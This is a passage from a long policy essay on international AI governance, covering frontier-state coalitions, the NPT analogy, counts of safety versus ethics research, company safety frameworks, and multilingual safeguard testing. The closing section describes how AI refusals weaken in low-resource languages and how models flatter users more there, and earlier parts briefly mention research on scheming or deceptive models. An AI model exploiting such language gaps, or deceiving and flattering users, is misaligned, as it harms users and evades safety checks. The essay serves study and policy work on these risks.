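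Their best example of trust is M-PESA, the Kenyan service for sending money by phone. They credit its institutional backing and strong security with persuading people to use it. But its history also supports Enkhbayar, because a few well-chosen safeguards at the start seem to have been enough. Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start in 2007 without a full set of rules for mobile money, on conditions that included keeping customers' money in a trust account. Detailed regulations followed only in 2014.

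Cybercrime shows that insecure systems are expensive. A ransomware attack in 2022 hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and, according to Wiaterek and colleagues, cost around 2.4% of a year's GDP. That is a heavy loss, though Costa Rica's economy still grew by more than 4% that year. Wiaterek and colleagues also put the cost of cybercrime in Africa in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, which can't be right because it would make the continent's economy less than half the size of Kenya's. The dollar amount is nearer 0.15% of Africa's GDP. Neither case involved an AI system failing, and the remedy in both is ordinary computer security, which even a government that rejects "paranoia" has reason to buy.

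The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost over $2 billion and never produced any power. Wiaterek and colleagues use it to show what happens when a country imports technology without attention to local risks, and the site is near a volcano. The government that mothballed the plant in 1986 was also reacting to Chernobyl and to allegations of corruption under Ferdinand Marcos. Someone who puts access first could cite Bataan as a case where fear left a poor country short of electricity, since the Philippines suffered severe blackouts a few years later.

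Wiaterek and colleagues say that public trust in AI is already high across the Global Majority, which further complicates the argument from trust. If so, distrust can't be holding back adoption there now, and lack of internet access is a far likelier cause. Safety spending would then work more like insurance against a scandal that could destroy that trust. On investment, Milei assumes that companies prefer fewer rules, while Wiaterek and colleagues assume that they prefer predictable ones. They cite no study comparing adoption or investment in similar countries with stronger and weaker safeguards, which would be needed to decide between the two views.

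Kenya's national digital identity card is more direct evidence that neglecting safety can slow a project down. The government spent billions of shillings on the scheme, and in October 2021 the High Court ruled the rollout unlawful because officials had not first assessed the risks to people's data. A later government replaced the card with a new one. People who put access first can fairly reply that a law stopped the project, not harm to citizens. But Kenya had passed the law itself, and the assessment would have cost very little compared with the cards.

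## The case for starting with the few states that build frontier AI

Only a few governments have power over the companies that build frontier AI. Kenya's High Court, for example, could stop a Kenyan identity card, but it has no power over a training run in Texas. Some people would therefore have those few governments agree on limits first and the rest of the world join later.

### Why a small group might go first

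Very few countries build frontier models. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts even the EU's share of AI compute at 5%. A rule that bound American and Chinese companies would therefore cover nearly all frontier training, and adding a country such as Bolivia would hardly extend that coverage.

Small groups should also find it easier to agree. GovAI, a British research organisation, published Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* on its blog shortly before the Bletchley summit. The post argues against rich countries meeting alone, but first sets out their reasons for doing so. Every extra party brings more interests to reconcile, and rules that a few countries write can spread later. For example, the OECD and the G20 first discussed a global minimum tax on companies, and more than 130 countries eventually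 joined the plan.

The tax plan also shows the drawback of inviting countries late. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka refused to join in 2021. African governments then took the subject to the UN, whose members voted in 2023 to begin work on a separate tax convention. The negotiators have until 2027 to finish it, and a similar four-year wait would be very long in a field that changes as fast as AI.

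Speed matters most to people who think the danger is near. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. A treaty among 193 states would probably take longer than an act of Congress.

Wide access to a model can itself be unsafe. Anthropic gave only about 40 technology firms and selected institutions access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it then described as its most capable model. UN Today objects that a private company made this choice without international oversight, but also says the model may be able to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A general release could have helped criminals as much as it helped legitimate users such as hospitals.

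Together, these points make a serious case for starting with a few states. If a catastrophe may be two years away and two governments could prevent it, waiting for a universal treaty endangers everyone, including the people the treaty is meant to bring in.

But the two governments would have to agree, and even if they agree about a danger, they may still refuse outside checks on how they respond to it. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) found in July that the major powers were beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks. At the UN Security Council in September, however, the United States rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

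Amodei's alternative is a coalition of democracies. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* describes members coordinating regulation, sharing advanced chips with trusted partners and restricting adversaries' access, with universal membership as a distant hope. The members might agree sooner than Washington and Beijing would, but they would leave out China, the second-largest builder of frontier AI and the source of the strongest models that anyone can download. The institute points out that an AI-designed bioweapon would threaten people whichever coalition their government belonged to.

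### Which objections apply now

Adan gives five reasons to include the Global South early. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by Podar, Baffour and other members of the youth network Encode, adds the risk that companies will exploit places with weak rules. Some of these reasons count against even a short-lived agreement among the states that build frontier AI, while others matter only if the agreement lasts.

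| Reason to include more countries | Against an agreement of a year or two | Over a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities spread to more countries | Weak for frontier models, strong for some biological tools | Strong |
| Early involvement wins later compliance | Weak if the agreement expires | Strong |
| Excluded states join rival coalitions | Moderate | Strong |
| Companies exploit weak rules elsewhere | Weak for training, strong for product testing | Strong |
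| Outsiders have knowledge that insiders lack | Moderate | Strong |
| Everyone affected deserves a say | Strong, unless there is an emergency | Strong |

More states gain AI capabilities as computing gets cheaper, knowledge spreads and models end up online, so an agreement among the states that build frontier AI today will leave out some that build it later. This spread takes time for frontier models, but biological design tools need comparatively little computing power, and Adan thinks many countries may already be able to build harmful ones. If one country fails to stop the publication of a tool that helps people make biological weapons, other countries' restraint may be useless. An agreement on these tools would therefore need many members from the start.

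Adan's evidence that exclusion leads to later resistance is weaker. It consists of two failed agreements led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. France, one of the negotiating countries, withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Both failures are better evidence that small groups of rich countries can't always agree among themselves than that exclusion causes resistance.

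Podar and colleagues argue that an agreement without the Global South will lack legitimacy and that fewer countries will comply. Their example is the UN's 2018 migration compact, but the governments that rejected it included the United States, Australia and Hungary, none of which had been excluded. Legitimacy would matter little at first, because American law can bind a company in California regardless of Kenyan opinion. It would matter much more once the agreement needed Indian inspectors or had to cover data centres in the Gulf.

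The argument that developers will move also needs to distinguish between training models and testing products. Podar and colleagues compare AI with the toxic waste that rich countries shipped to poorer ones in the 1980s and 1990s, a trade that led to the Basel Convention. A large training site takes years to build, and the United States can block exports of the chips, so a company could not quickly escape American rules by training in an unregulated country. Moving a product trial is far easier, as Cambridge Analytica's work in Nigeria suggests, so the waste trade is a closer parallel to product trials than to training.

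Outsiders' knowledge is useful immediately, but a small group of states can get some of it without giving outsiders a vote. Podar and colleagues cite research finding that the mobile money service M-PESA lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty, and note that mobile money also brought new kinds of fraud. Kenyan regulators could help design a test of whether a model assists such fraud, but they have no special knowledge of how large a training run should be before it needs a licence.

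The ethical objection doesn't depend on time, since people deserve a say from the beginning in decisions that affect them. An emergency can excuse acting before consulting them, as when firefighters break down a door. But that excuse lasts only as long as the emergency, so an emergency agreement should at least have an end date.

### The dual-use dilemma

Adan and colleagues explain that states with frontier AI restrict access to it because it is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. A model that helps a Nairobi hospital find flaws in its software could find the same flaws for a ransomware gang. The gang may get the model if the developer shares it, but withholding it leaves the flaws in the hospital's software until someone else builds a similar model and attacks.

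Adan and colleagues consider options ranging from countries building their own models to *structured access*, in which people use a model through a service that its developer controls. The developer can then monitor users and cut off a gang, but it can also cut off a hospital, perhaps because of a dispute between governments. The developer's control makes the arrangement safe, but a country that puts sovereignty first will dislike it.

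They propose three approaches:

- **Interest alignment** means finding terms that suit both sides. A frontier state might, for example, offer computing time to a country that accepts inspections.
- **Participatory architecture** means designing institutions so that excluded countries take part in decisions.
- **Safety assurance** means balancing wider access with security, for instance through checks that a recipient can keep a model out of criminal hands.

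Adan and colleagues also recommend stronger regional bodies to give smaller countries a joint voice. They recommend internet connections, national data infrastructure and AI education to widen access. These steps are worth taking, but they mostly don't address the dilemma. Safety assurance addresses it directly but raises the awkward question of who judges whether a country is safe enough. If the frontier states judge alone, access still depends on their goodwill.

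*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses an international body that would develop advanced AI or spread its benefits. The body might require countries to join a governance regime before becoming members, and it might exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. Such a condition would at least give governments a reason to accept controls.

Later work has looked for ways to share AI more widely, but *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) found that AI governance still had no systematic mechanisms for doing so. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests patent pools, which have made medicines more widely available, and open licences with safeguards. The comparison with medicine is only partly convincing, because a factory in India can copy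 a drug once the patent holder gives permission, but permission to copy a frontier model is of little use without its files and the chips to run it.

### Pacing the frontier

The dispute became practical in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation, including outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

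If the IMF's modest forecast for sub-Saharan Africa is right, the region would lose very little from the wait itself. Slower progress at the frontier could even help countries that are behind, because they would have less catching up to do.

Pacing could lead to exclusion, because leaders have little reason to slow down if others can overtake them, so they may try to hold back their followers too. Amodei's June essay lists export controls on chips among the policies that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had already supported. Unlike a limit on the leaders' own training, which protects everyone, these controls also protect the leaders' position.

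Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, drew much the same distinction at the Security Council on 23 September, when he warned that pacing must not become gatekeeping. He said that if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held others back, existing divides would widen and a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion" (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

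Dar wanted people to limit the speed and nature of future AI capabilities. According to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026), he also welcomed the recognition that competition is driving a race that nobody can win safely. He objected to leaving decisions to "a handful of companies or capitals" and wanted those decisions taken up in UN forums open to every state.

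In the same speech, Dar said that Pakistan was a founding member of China's new AI organisation. Adan had warned in 2023 that excluded countries might turn to China, and this looks like an early case. Pakistan may equally have joined because of its long friendship with China, which would have made membership attractive anyway.

One way to guard against gatekeeping is to negotiate limits and access together. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single framework covering both a common system for evaluating frontier models and equitable access to AI's benefits. Developing countries could then refuse the evaluation system unless they also got access. However, a dispute about funding could delay an urgent safety rule.

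Finland and Norway began at the other end, mostly with states that don't build frontier AI. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks for three things:

1. Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
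3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The 22 leaders who signed at the launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the presidents of Kenya and South Africa and the prime minister of Singapore, but nobody from Latin America or South Asia. By 25 September the list had grown to 26 countries, still without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

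The text partly meets Pakistan's concern, because it calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. But it offers other regions expertise and evaluation rather than chips or models. Its signatories also have limited power over the developers. The European Commission probably has the most, because companies want to sell in the EU. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland’s AI Safety Push* that some of the largest AI companies joined governments in Paris on 9 November in pledging to test powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents.

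### The nuclear bargain

Pakistan has previously resisted a division between a few capable states and everyone else. It refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) while India stayed out, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All five had tested a nuclear device before 1967.

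| | Nuclear-weapon states | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| What they promised | Not to pass on nuclear weapons, to share civil nuclear technology, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament | Not to acquire nuclear weapons, to accept international inspections |
| What they gained | Recognition of their status, fewer nuclear rivals | Access to civil technology, more confidence that their neighbours would not build the bomb, a promise of disarmament |

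The negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly support starting with a few states. Despite their bitter rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967. Non-aligned states then won firmer promises on civil technology and disarmament before the treaty opened for signature. Nearly every country has since joined, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries could have them by the 1970s. The treaty was only partly responsible for limiting their spread, because alliances and the cost of a bomb also held countries back.

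The capable states kept their side of the bargain less well, and none of the five has given up its weapons. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, exporting countries formed a group to restrict nuclear trade. In 2008 that group made an exception for India, which had never signed the treaty. Countries that had kept the rules for decades could reasonably ask what they had gained by doing so.

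The comparison between the NPT and AI fails in several ways, one of which favours pacing. The NPT required most countries to give up weapons immediately and left disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states for later. Pacing would require the leading AI states to restrain themselves first, so everyone else would get some protection from the start.

Other differences make an AI bargain harder to keep. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, whereas weapons usually need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. No similar measurement separates a model that defends hospitals from one that attacks them, so a promise to share only the peaceful technology would be much harder to carry out. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Private companies build most frontier AI, so governments would have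 to control firms that may be richer than many of the treaty's members.

The line between the two groups would also move. A country that gave up nuclear weapons in 1970 knew roughly what it was giving up, but nobody can say what a limit on AI models agreed in 2026 would rule out by 2030. Excluded countries would therefore have good reason to insist on a date for renegotiation. The NPT originally had such a date, 25 years after it took effect, but in 1995 its members extended the treaty indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

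## How narrow AI safety research is, and whether it crowds out present harms

Critics of AI safety often say that the field studies too few kinds of harm, and that its concern with catastrophe takes attention and money away from harms that people already suffer. These are separate claims, since a field can be narrow without drawing resources away from other work. Several researchers have tested the first claim by counting papers, but their answers differ, mainly because they define safety differently.

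### A count of 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro published the most detailed count in November 2026. It covers 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences deal with machine learning or language technology. The other three, with 2.5% of the papers, specialise in ethics and society. Silva and Oduro expected safety research to leave out harm to Black people, based on Wynter's argument that one kind of person has come to stand for all of humanity. They also set out which results would count against this expectation.

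Language models sorted the papers in two stages:

1. A cheap model read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. When in doubt it chose safety or ethics, because the second stage could remove a paper but not bring one back. This left 8,374 papers.
2. A second model read those again with a longer prompt. It dropped papers in which safety or ethics was only a side note, and recorded each remaining paper's topic and methods and whether it mentioned race or harm to people. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

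| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all papers in 2020 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Share of all papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Mention harm to people | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Rely on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Name Black communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |

Language models can misread an abstract, so Silva and Oduro had another company's model relabel samples of the papers. The two sets of labels agreed on 98% of first-stage decisions to keep or drop a paper. In the second stage, they agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper. But most papers pass that test, so much of this agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A measure less affected by lopsided data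 gave 0.79. One of the researchers then judged the cases on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's labels in 96 of 131.

The total of 2,182 safety papers is therefore approximate, but the rise from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025 is far too large to come from labelling errors. Agreement on whether a paper names Black communities was high (kappa = 0.91).

Silva and Oduro's definitions matter more than the errors. They deliberately defined safety narrowly, much as developers' policies do, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Their instructions put social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a frontier-safety problem. A study of a racist chatbot would normally count as ethics, so it isn't surprising that no safety paper names Black communities.

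They acknowledge this problem and offer other measures, the best of which concerns vocabulary. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe the racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others study safety measures themselves and find that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave well, can harm speakers of African American English, but they present this as an ethics problem. A safety researcher who doesn't read ethics papers could easily miss that a safeguard is causing harm.

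The gap between 11% and 78% also needs careful interpretation. The ethics class consists of research on harm to people, so its figure is almost bound to be high. In both classes, a reference to catastrophic risk did not by itself count as a mention of harm to people, so a paper on preventing an AI-designed plague could be among the 89% of safety papers counted as mentioning none. The labels also rely on titles and abstracts, so they miss anything a paper discusses only in its body.

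The methods used in safety research are better evidence that it is narrow. Almost all of it evaluates models automatically, and only about one paper in a hundred collects data from people. Automatic tests would probably have missed the failures that focus groups of South Asians noticed in image models, because nobody had written a test for those failures.

### Black communities and the Global Majority

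Harm to Black people is a different subject from harm to the Global Majority. A paper on Black Americans counts towards the 77, although the people it concerns live in one of the world's richest countries, while a paper on caste in India does not. The topic labels that Silva and Oduro assigned to ethics papers give a more direct measure:

| Main topic | Ethics papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 949 |
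| Fairness in decisions such as lending or hiring | 883 |
| Labour and data work | 58 |
| Global South and decolonial perspectives | 42 |
| Environmental and societal impact | 33 |
| Surveillance and policing | 27 |

The last four topics, which come up often in writing from the Global Majority, account for 160 papers, less than 4% of ethics research. Safety researchers rarely study Kenyan data workers, and most ethics researchers don't either. If all 2,182 safety papers had been ethics papers with the same mix of topics as the existing ones, there would be only about 22 more papers on the Global South.

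Catastrophic risks aren't the main subject of the safety papers either. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers on the four catastrophic topics they counted: 14 on models that scheme or deceive, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 2 on controlling models that may be untrustworthy and 1 on biological risk. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers.

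This counts against the charge that safety researchers are too busy with extinction to study anything else. But 28 probably understates how much catastrophe matters to the field. Many people work on interpretability or alignment because they fear losing control of AI, even if their abstracts don't say so. The count also leaves out workshops, preprints, conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and companies' own reports, where they publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities.

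### How definitions change the picture

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) describe a much broader field. They searched two databases for AI research with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. The search ended on 1 November 2023, and they kept 383 of almost 2,800 candidate papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on corrupted images or wrongly labelled data. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers directly about existential risk.

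They conclude that AI safety continues older engineering traditions such as aviation safety. They also worry that equating AI safety with preventing extinction drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and leads people who doubt the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

But this is a different kind of breadth from the one Okolo or Segun and colleagues want. A classifier that copes with corrupted images is useful now, but has little to do with labour, language or who makes decisions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers about a single application with no wider lessons, which would rule out many studies of, say, credit scoring in Kenya. Their review is good evidence that most peer-reviewed safety research before late 2023 was not about extinction, but much weaker evidence that the field covered the harms Global Majority writers describe.

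Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 AI safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected the papers using keyword lists and then a language model. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile.

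Most of the concentration behind the 58% figure comes from the network's dependence on a few prolific people, whatever they study. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. The camps also overlap, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists. Even a complete separation wouldn't show that one side was taking resources from the other, because researchers in fields that do each other no harm, such as cardiology and dentistry, also rarely write papers together.

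Two invented papers show how the definitions work:

| Study | Image classifier that fails in fog | Chatbot that stereotypes Dalits |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Reliability | Ethics |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety | Ethics |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Safety | Included only if it is presented as a matter of safety, robustness or alignment |

Silva and Oduro compared their classifications with Roytburg and Miller's for the 4,317 papers that both pairs had classified. The classifications largely match for ethics. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning, and most of the rest as ethics.

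Neither definition is wrong. The broad one is suited to asking whether engineers are trying to make AI dependable. The narrow one is better for finding out which research developers' safety policies are based on, but it can't be used to show that AI safety as a whole ignores people, because it excludes much of the field.

### Which harms make a developer act

The narrow definition affects frontier safety frameworks in practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, most of which contain if-then rules. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets a threshold at which a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic has to strengthen its protections.

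The policies cover these risks:

| Risk | Policies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks, including malware | 11 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomy | 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 |
| Discrimination | 2 |

NVIDIA and Cohere are the two companies that cover discrimination, but neither has a capability threshold for it. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out NVIDIA's policy, which lists discrimination at scale as one of four hazards of frontier models and names two tests for biased language. An independent body, such as NVIDIA's ethics committee, has to approve a frontier model. This review is required because the model has a wide range of undefined capabilities, so it would take place whether or not anyone had found discrimination. NVIDIA said it was not developing any frontier models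 at the time.

NVIDIA's method of scoring hazards gives less weight to harms that build up slowly:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The maximum score is 64. A sudden harm gets 2 points for speed of onset and a gradual or cumulative one gets 0.5. A harm that is very likely (4 points), permanent (2), hard to detect (1) and uniform in its occurrence (1) scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 32 if it is sudden, but 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 20 if it builds up gradually. A biased hiring tool harms applicants one at a time, so it would get the lower score. The formula also has no term for the number of people harmed.

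Cohere (2025), which sells AI to businesses, takes discrimination more seriously in its framework. In its example of a model that summarises CVs for a hiring manager, it rates both the likelihood and the severity of discrimination as high. It rates the likelihood that someone will use its models to write malware as low, because its business customers control what their staff do. It also says a model could do harm by refusing to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones. This is close to what many Global Majority writers ask for, though Cohere promises testing and mitigation without specifying a level of discrimination at which it would hold a model back.

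The comparison describes the policies as of December 2025, and all twelve companies say they will update them. In November 2026 Silva and Oduro still named NVIDIA and Cohere as the only exceptions, but they relied on a survey of frameworks from early that year.

### Does fear of catastrophe distract the public?

Even if safety research and company policies are narrow, they may not be crowding anything out. Crowding out could mean that the public worries less about present harms, that research on them gets less money, or that governments do less about them. The best evidence is about how much the public worries.

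*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later studies also asked how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

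The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about existential risk. In the first study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and in the third by 0.25. The effects on views of immediate harms were mixed:

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of existential-risk headlines |
|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 in study 1, +0.12 in study 3 |
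| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 in study 2, +0.07 in study 3 |
| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 in study 2, +0.11 in study 3 |

Only the drop of 0.42 fits the distraction claim. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. Of the increases, only the 0.18 increase was clearly significant after correction. In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

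This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make Americans care less about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage. The main test also let participants rate every risk as high, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose which risks to put on the front page. And none of the participants lived in a Global Majority country, so we don't know how Kenyans or Brazilians would respond. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes draws a suitably modest conclusion, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

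### Money and researchers' time

There is much less evidence on money. The number of papers gives a rough idea of how researchers spend their time, and ethics research has not shrunk. Silva and Oduro counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, which means ethics grew faster than the conferences themselves. Papers focusing on race rose from 17 to 69. At the machine learning and language conferences, where safety grew most, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025, but that is about its six-year average there. Ethics might still have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many new researchers.

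Some American grants also suggest that attention to extinction risk has not crowded out funding for work on present harms. In August 2023, a few months after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. These sums rule out an immediate collapse in funding, but they don't show what happened in later years or to groups in Africa and Asia.

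Crowding out also depends on what donors would otherwise fund. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of research on catastrophic AI risk and also supports work against malaria. If it gave less to AI safety, the money might well go to health in poor countries rather than to research on biased algorithms. AI safety could then be reducing health funding for the Global Majority, although critics have a different loss in mind.

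The word "safety" can also attract money for broader work, as it has for the African hub in Cape Town. Competition is more likely where a single budget covers both kinds of harm, as in a government safety institute. A good test would be to compare what such bodies and the main foundations spent on each before and after 2023.

### Policy attention

Governments have limited time, so an alarming subject could push others off the agenda even if voters still care about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. It adds that the survey results do not rule this out, since they concern individuals rather than institutions.

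The Bletchley summit supports the argument. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one with AI's effects on society. The British organisers said existing international processes were better suited to addressing present harms. That is a reasonable division of labour if those processes work, but few countries had any say in it.

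American policy gives less support to the claim that AI safety crowds out work on present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and also dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In its AI plan that July, his administration told the federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. Fear of extinction can hardly explain this, because the plan's main aim was to speed up AI development and the administration objected to the work on present harms itself.

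*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that lawmakers increasingly use AI companies' safety frameworks as a source and reference. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that wrongly rejected a million loan applicants would not meet this definition, because each rejection is a separate incident.

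But two days after the governor signed the bill, California's new rules against discrimination by automated hiring tools came into force. A government can evidently regulate both kinds of harm at once. The two laws protect different people, though. The safeguards a developer builds into a model to prevent its use for bioweapons usually apply wherever the model is used, while the hiring rules help people who apply for jobs in California. In a country where no regulator can inspect hiring software, nobody may be responsible for harms that the developer's framework leaves out.

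## How well AI safeguards protect people outside English

A model's safeguards may not work equally well in every language, and recent tests have produced different estimates of the gap. When government institutes tested two models, results in other languages were fairly close to those in English. A study of four West African languages found that a model's refusal rate fell by more than half in two of them. Much of this variation comes from which models the researchers tested and how they measured safety.

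### Why English safeguards may not carry over

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with good answers and rewarding answers that people or other models rate as safe. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, this training rarely happens outside English, and then only in a few languages with plenty of data. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Speakers of the rest depend on the model applying what it learned in English to their language.

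*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and traces safety failures in these languages to shortages of text, training examples and tests. A language with little text online makes up little of a model's early training, so the model understands it less well and safety training has less to build on. Few native speakers have supplied examples of good and bad answers for that training. Tests in the language are also scarce, so the failures are hard to notice.

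The way models split text into pieces, called tokens, may add to the problem, because a word that is one token in English may need several in Burmese or Lao. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models a user's opinion and two ready-made replies, one agreeing and one declining or disagreeing, and measured which reply each model rated as more probable per token. In five languages almost absent from such models' training, including Burmese, Lao and Khmer, the models favoured the agreeing reply 11 to 36 percentage points more often than in widely used languages. The gap was about as large for illegal activities as for harmless topics.

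Agreement rose with the number of tokens per word, but languages whose words are split into more tokens also tend to have little training data, so the splitting may not be the cause. Two of the models, Gemma 3 and the Indian model Sarvam-M, showed almost no gap in a middle group of languages that included Hindi and Tamil. Their developers had trained them for languages in that group, which suggests that better data can close much of the gap.

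A flawed test can also make a model look safer or less safe than it is. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined a widely used set of translated harmful prompts and found that one translation had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", a harmless request. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable problems in 11% of the translations they checked. But after allowing for general differences between models and languages, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was to handle safely in a given language than in English. Bad translations therefore distort some individual results but can't explain the whole gap between English and other languages.

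### The governments' joint test

Government bodies from eight countries and the EU ran a joint test in the months up to February 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, report the results, which Singapore's institute had first put online in June 2025. The testers used two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The test had four steps:

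1. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations.
2. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on both models.
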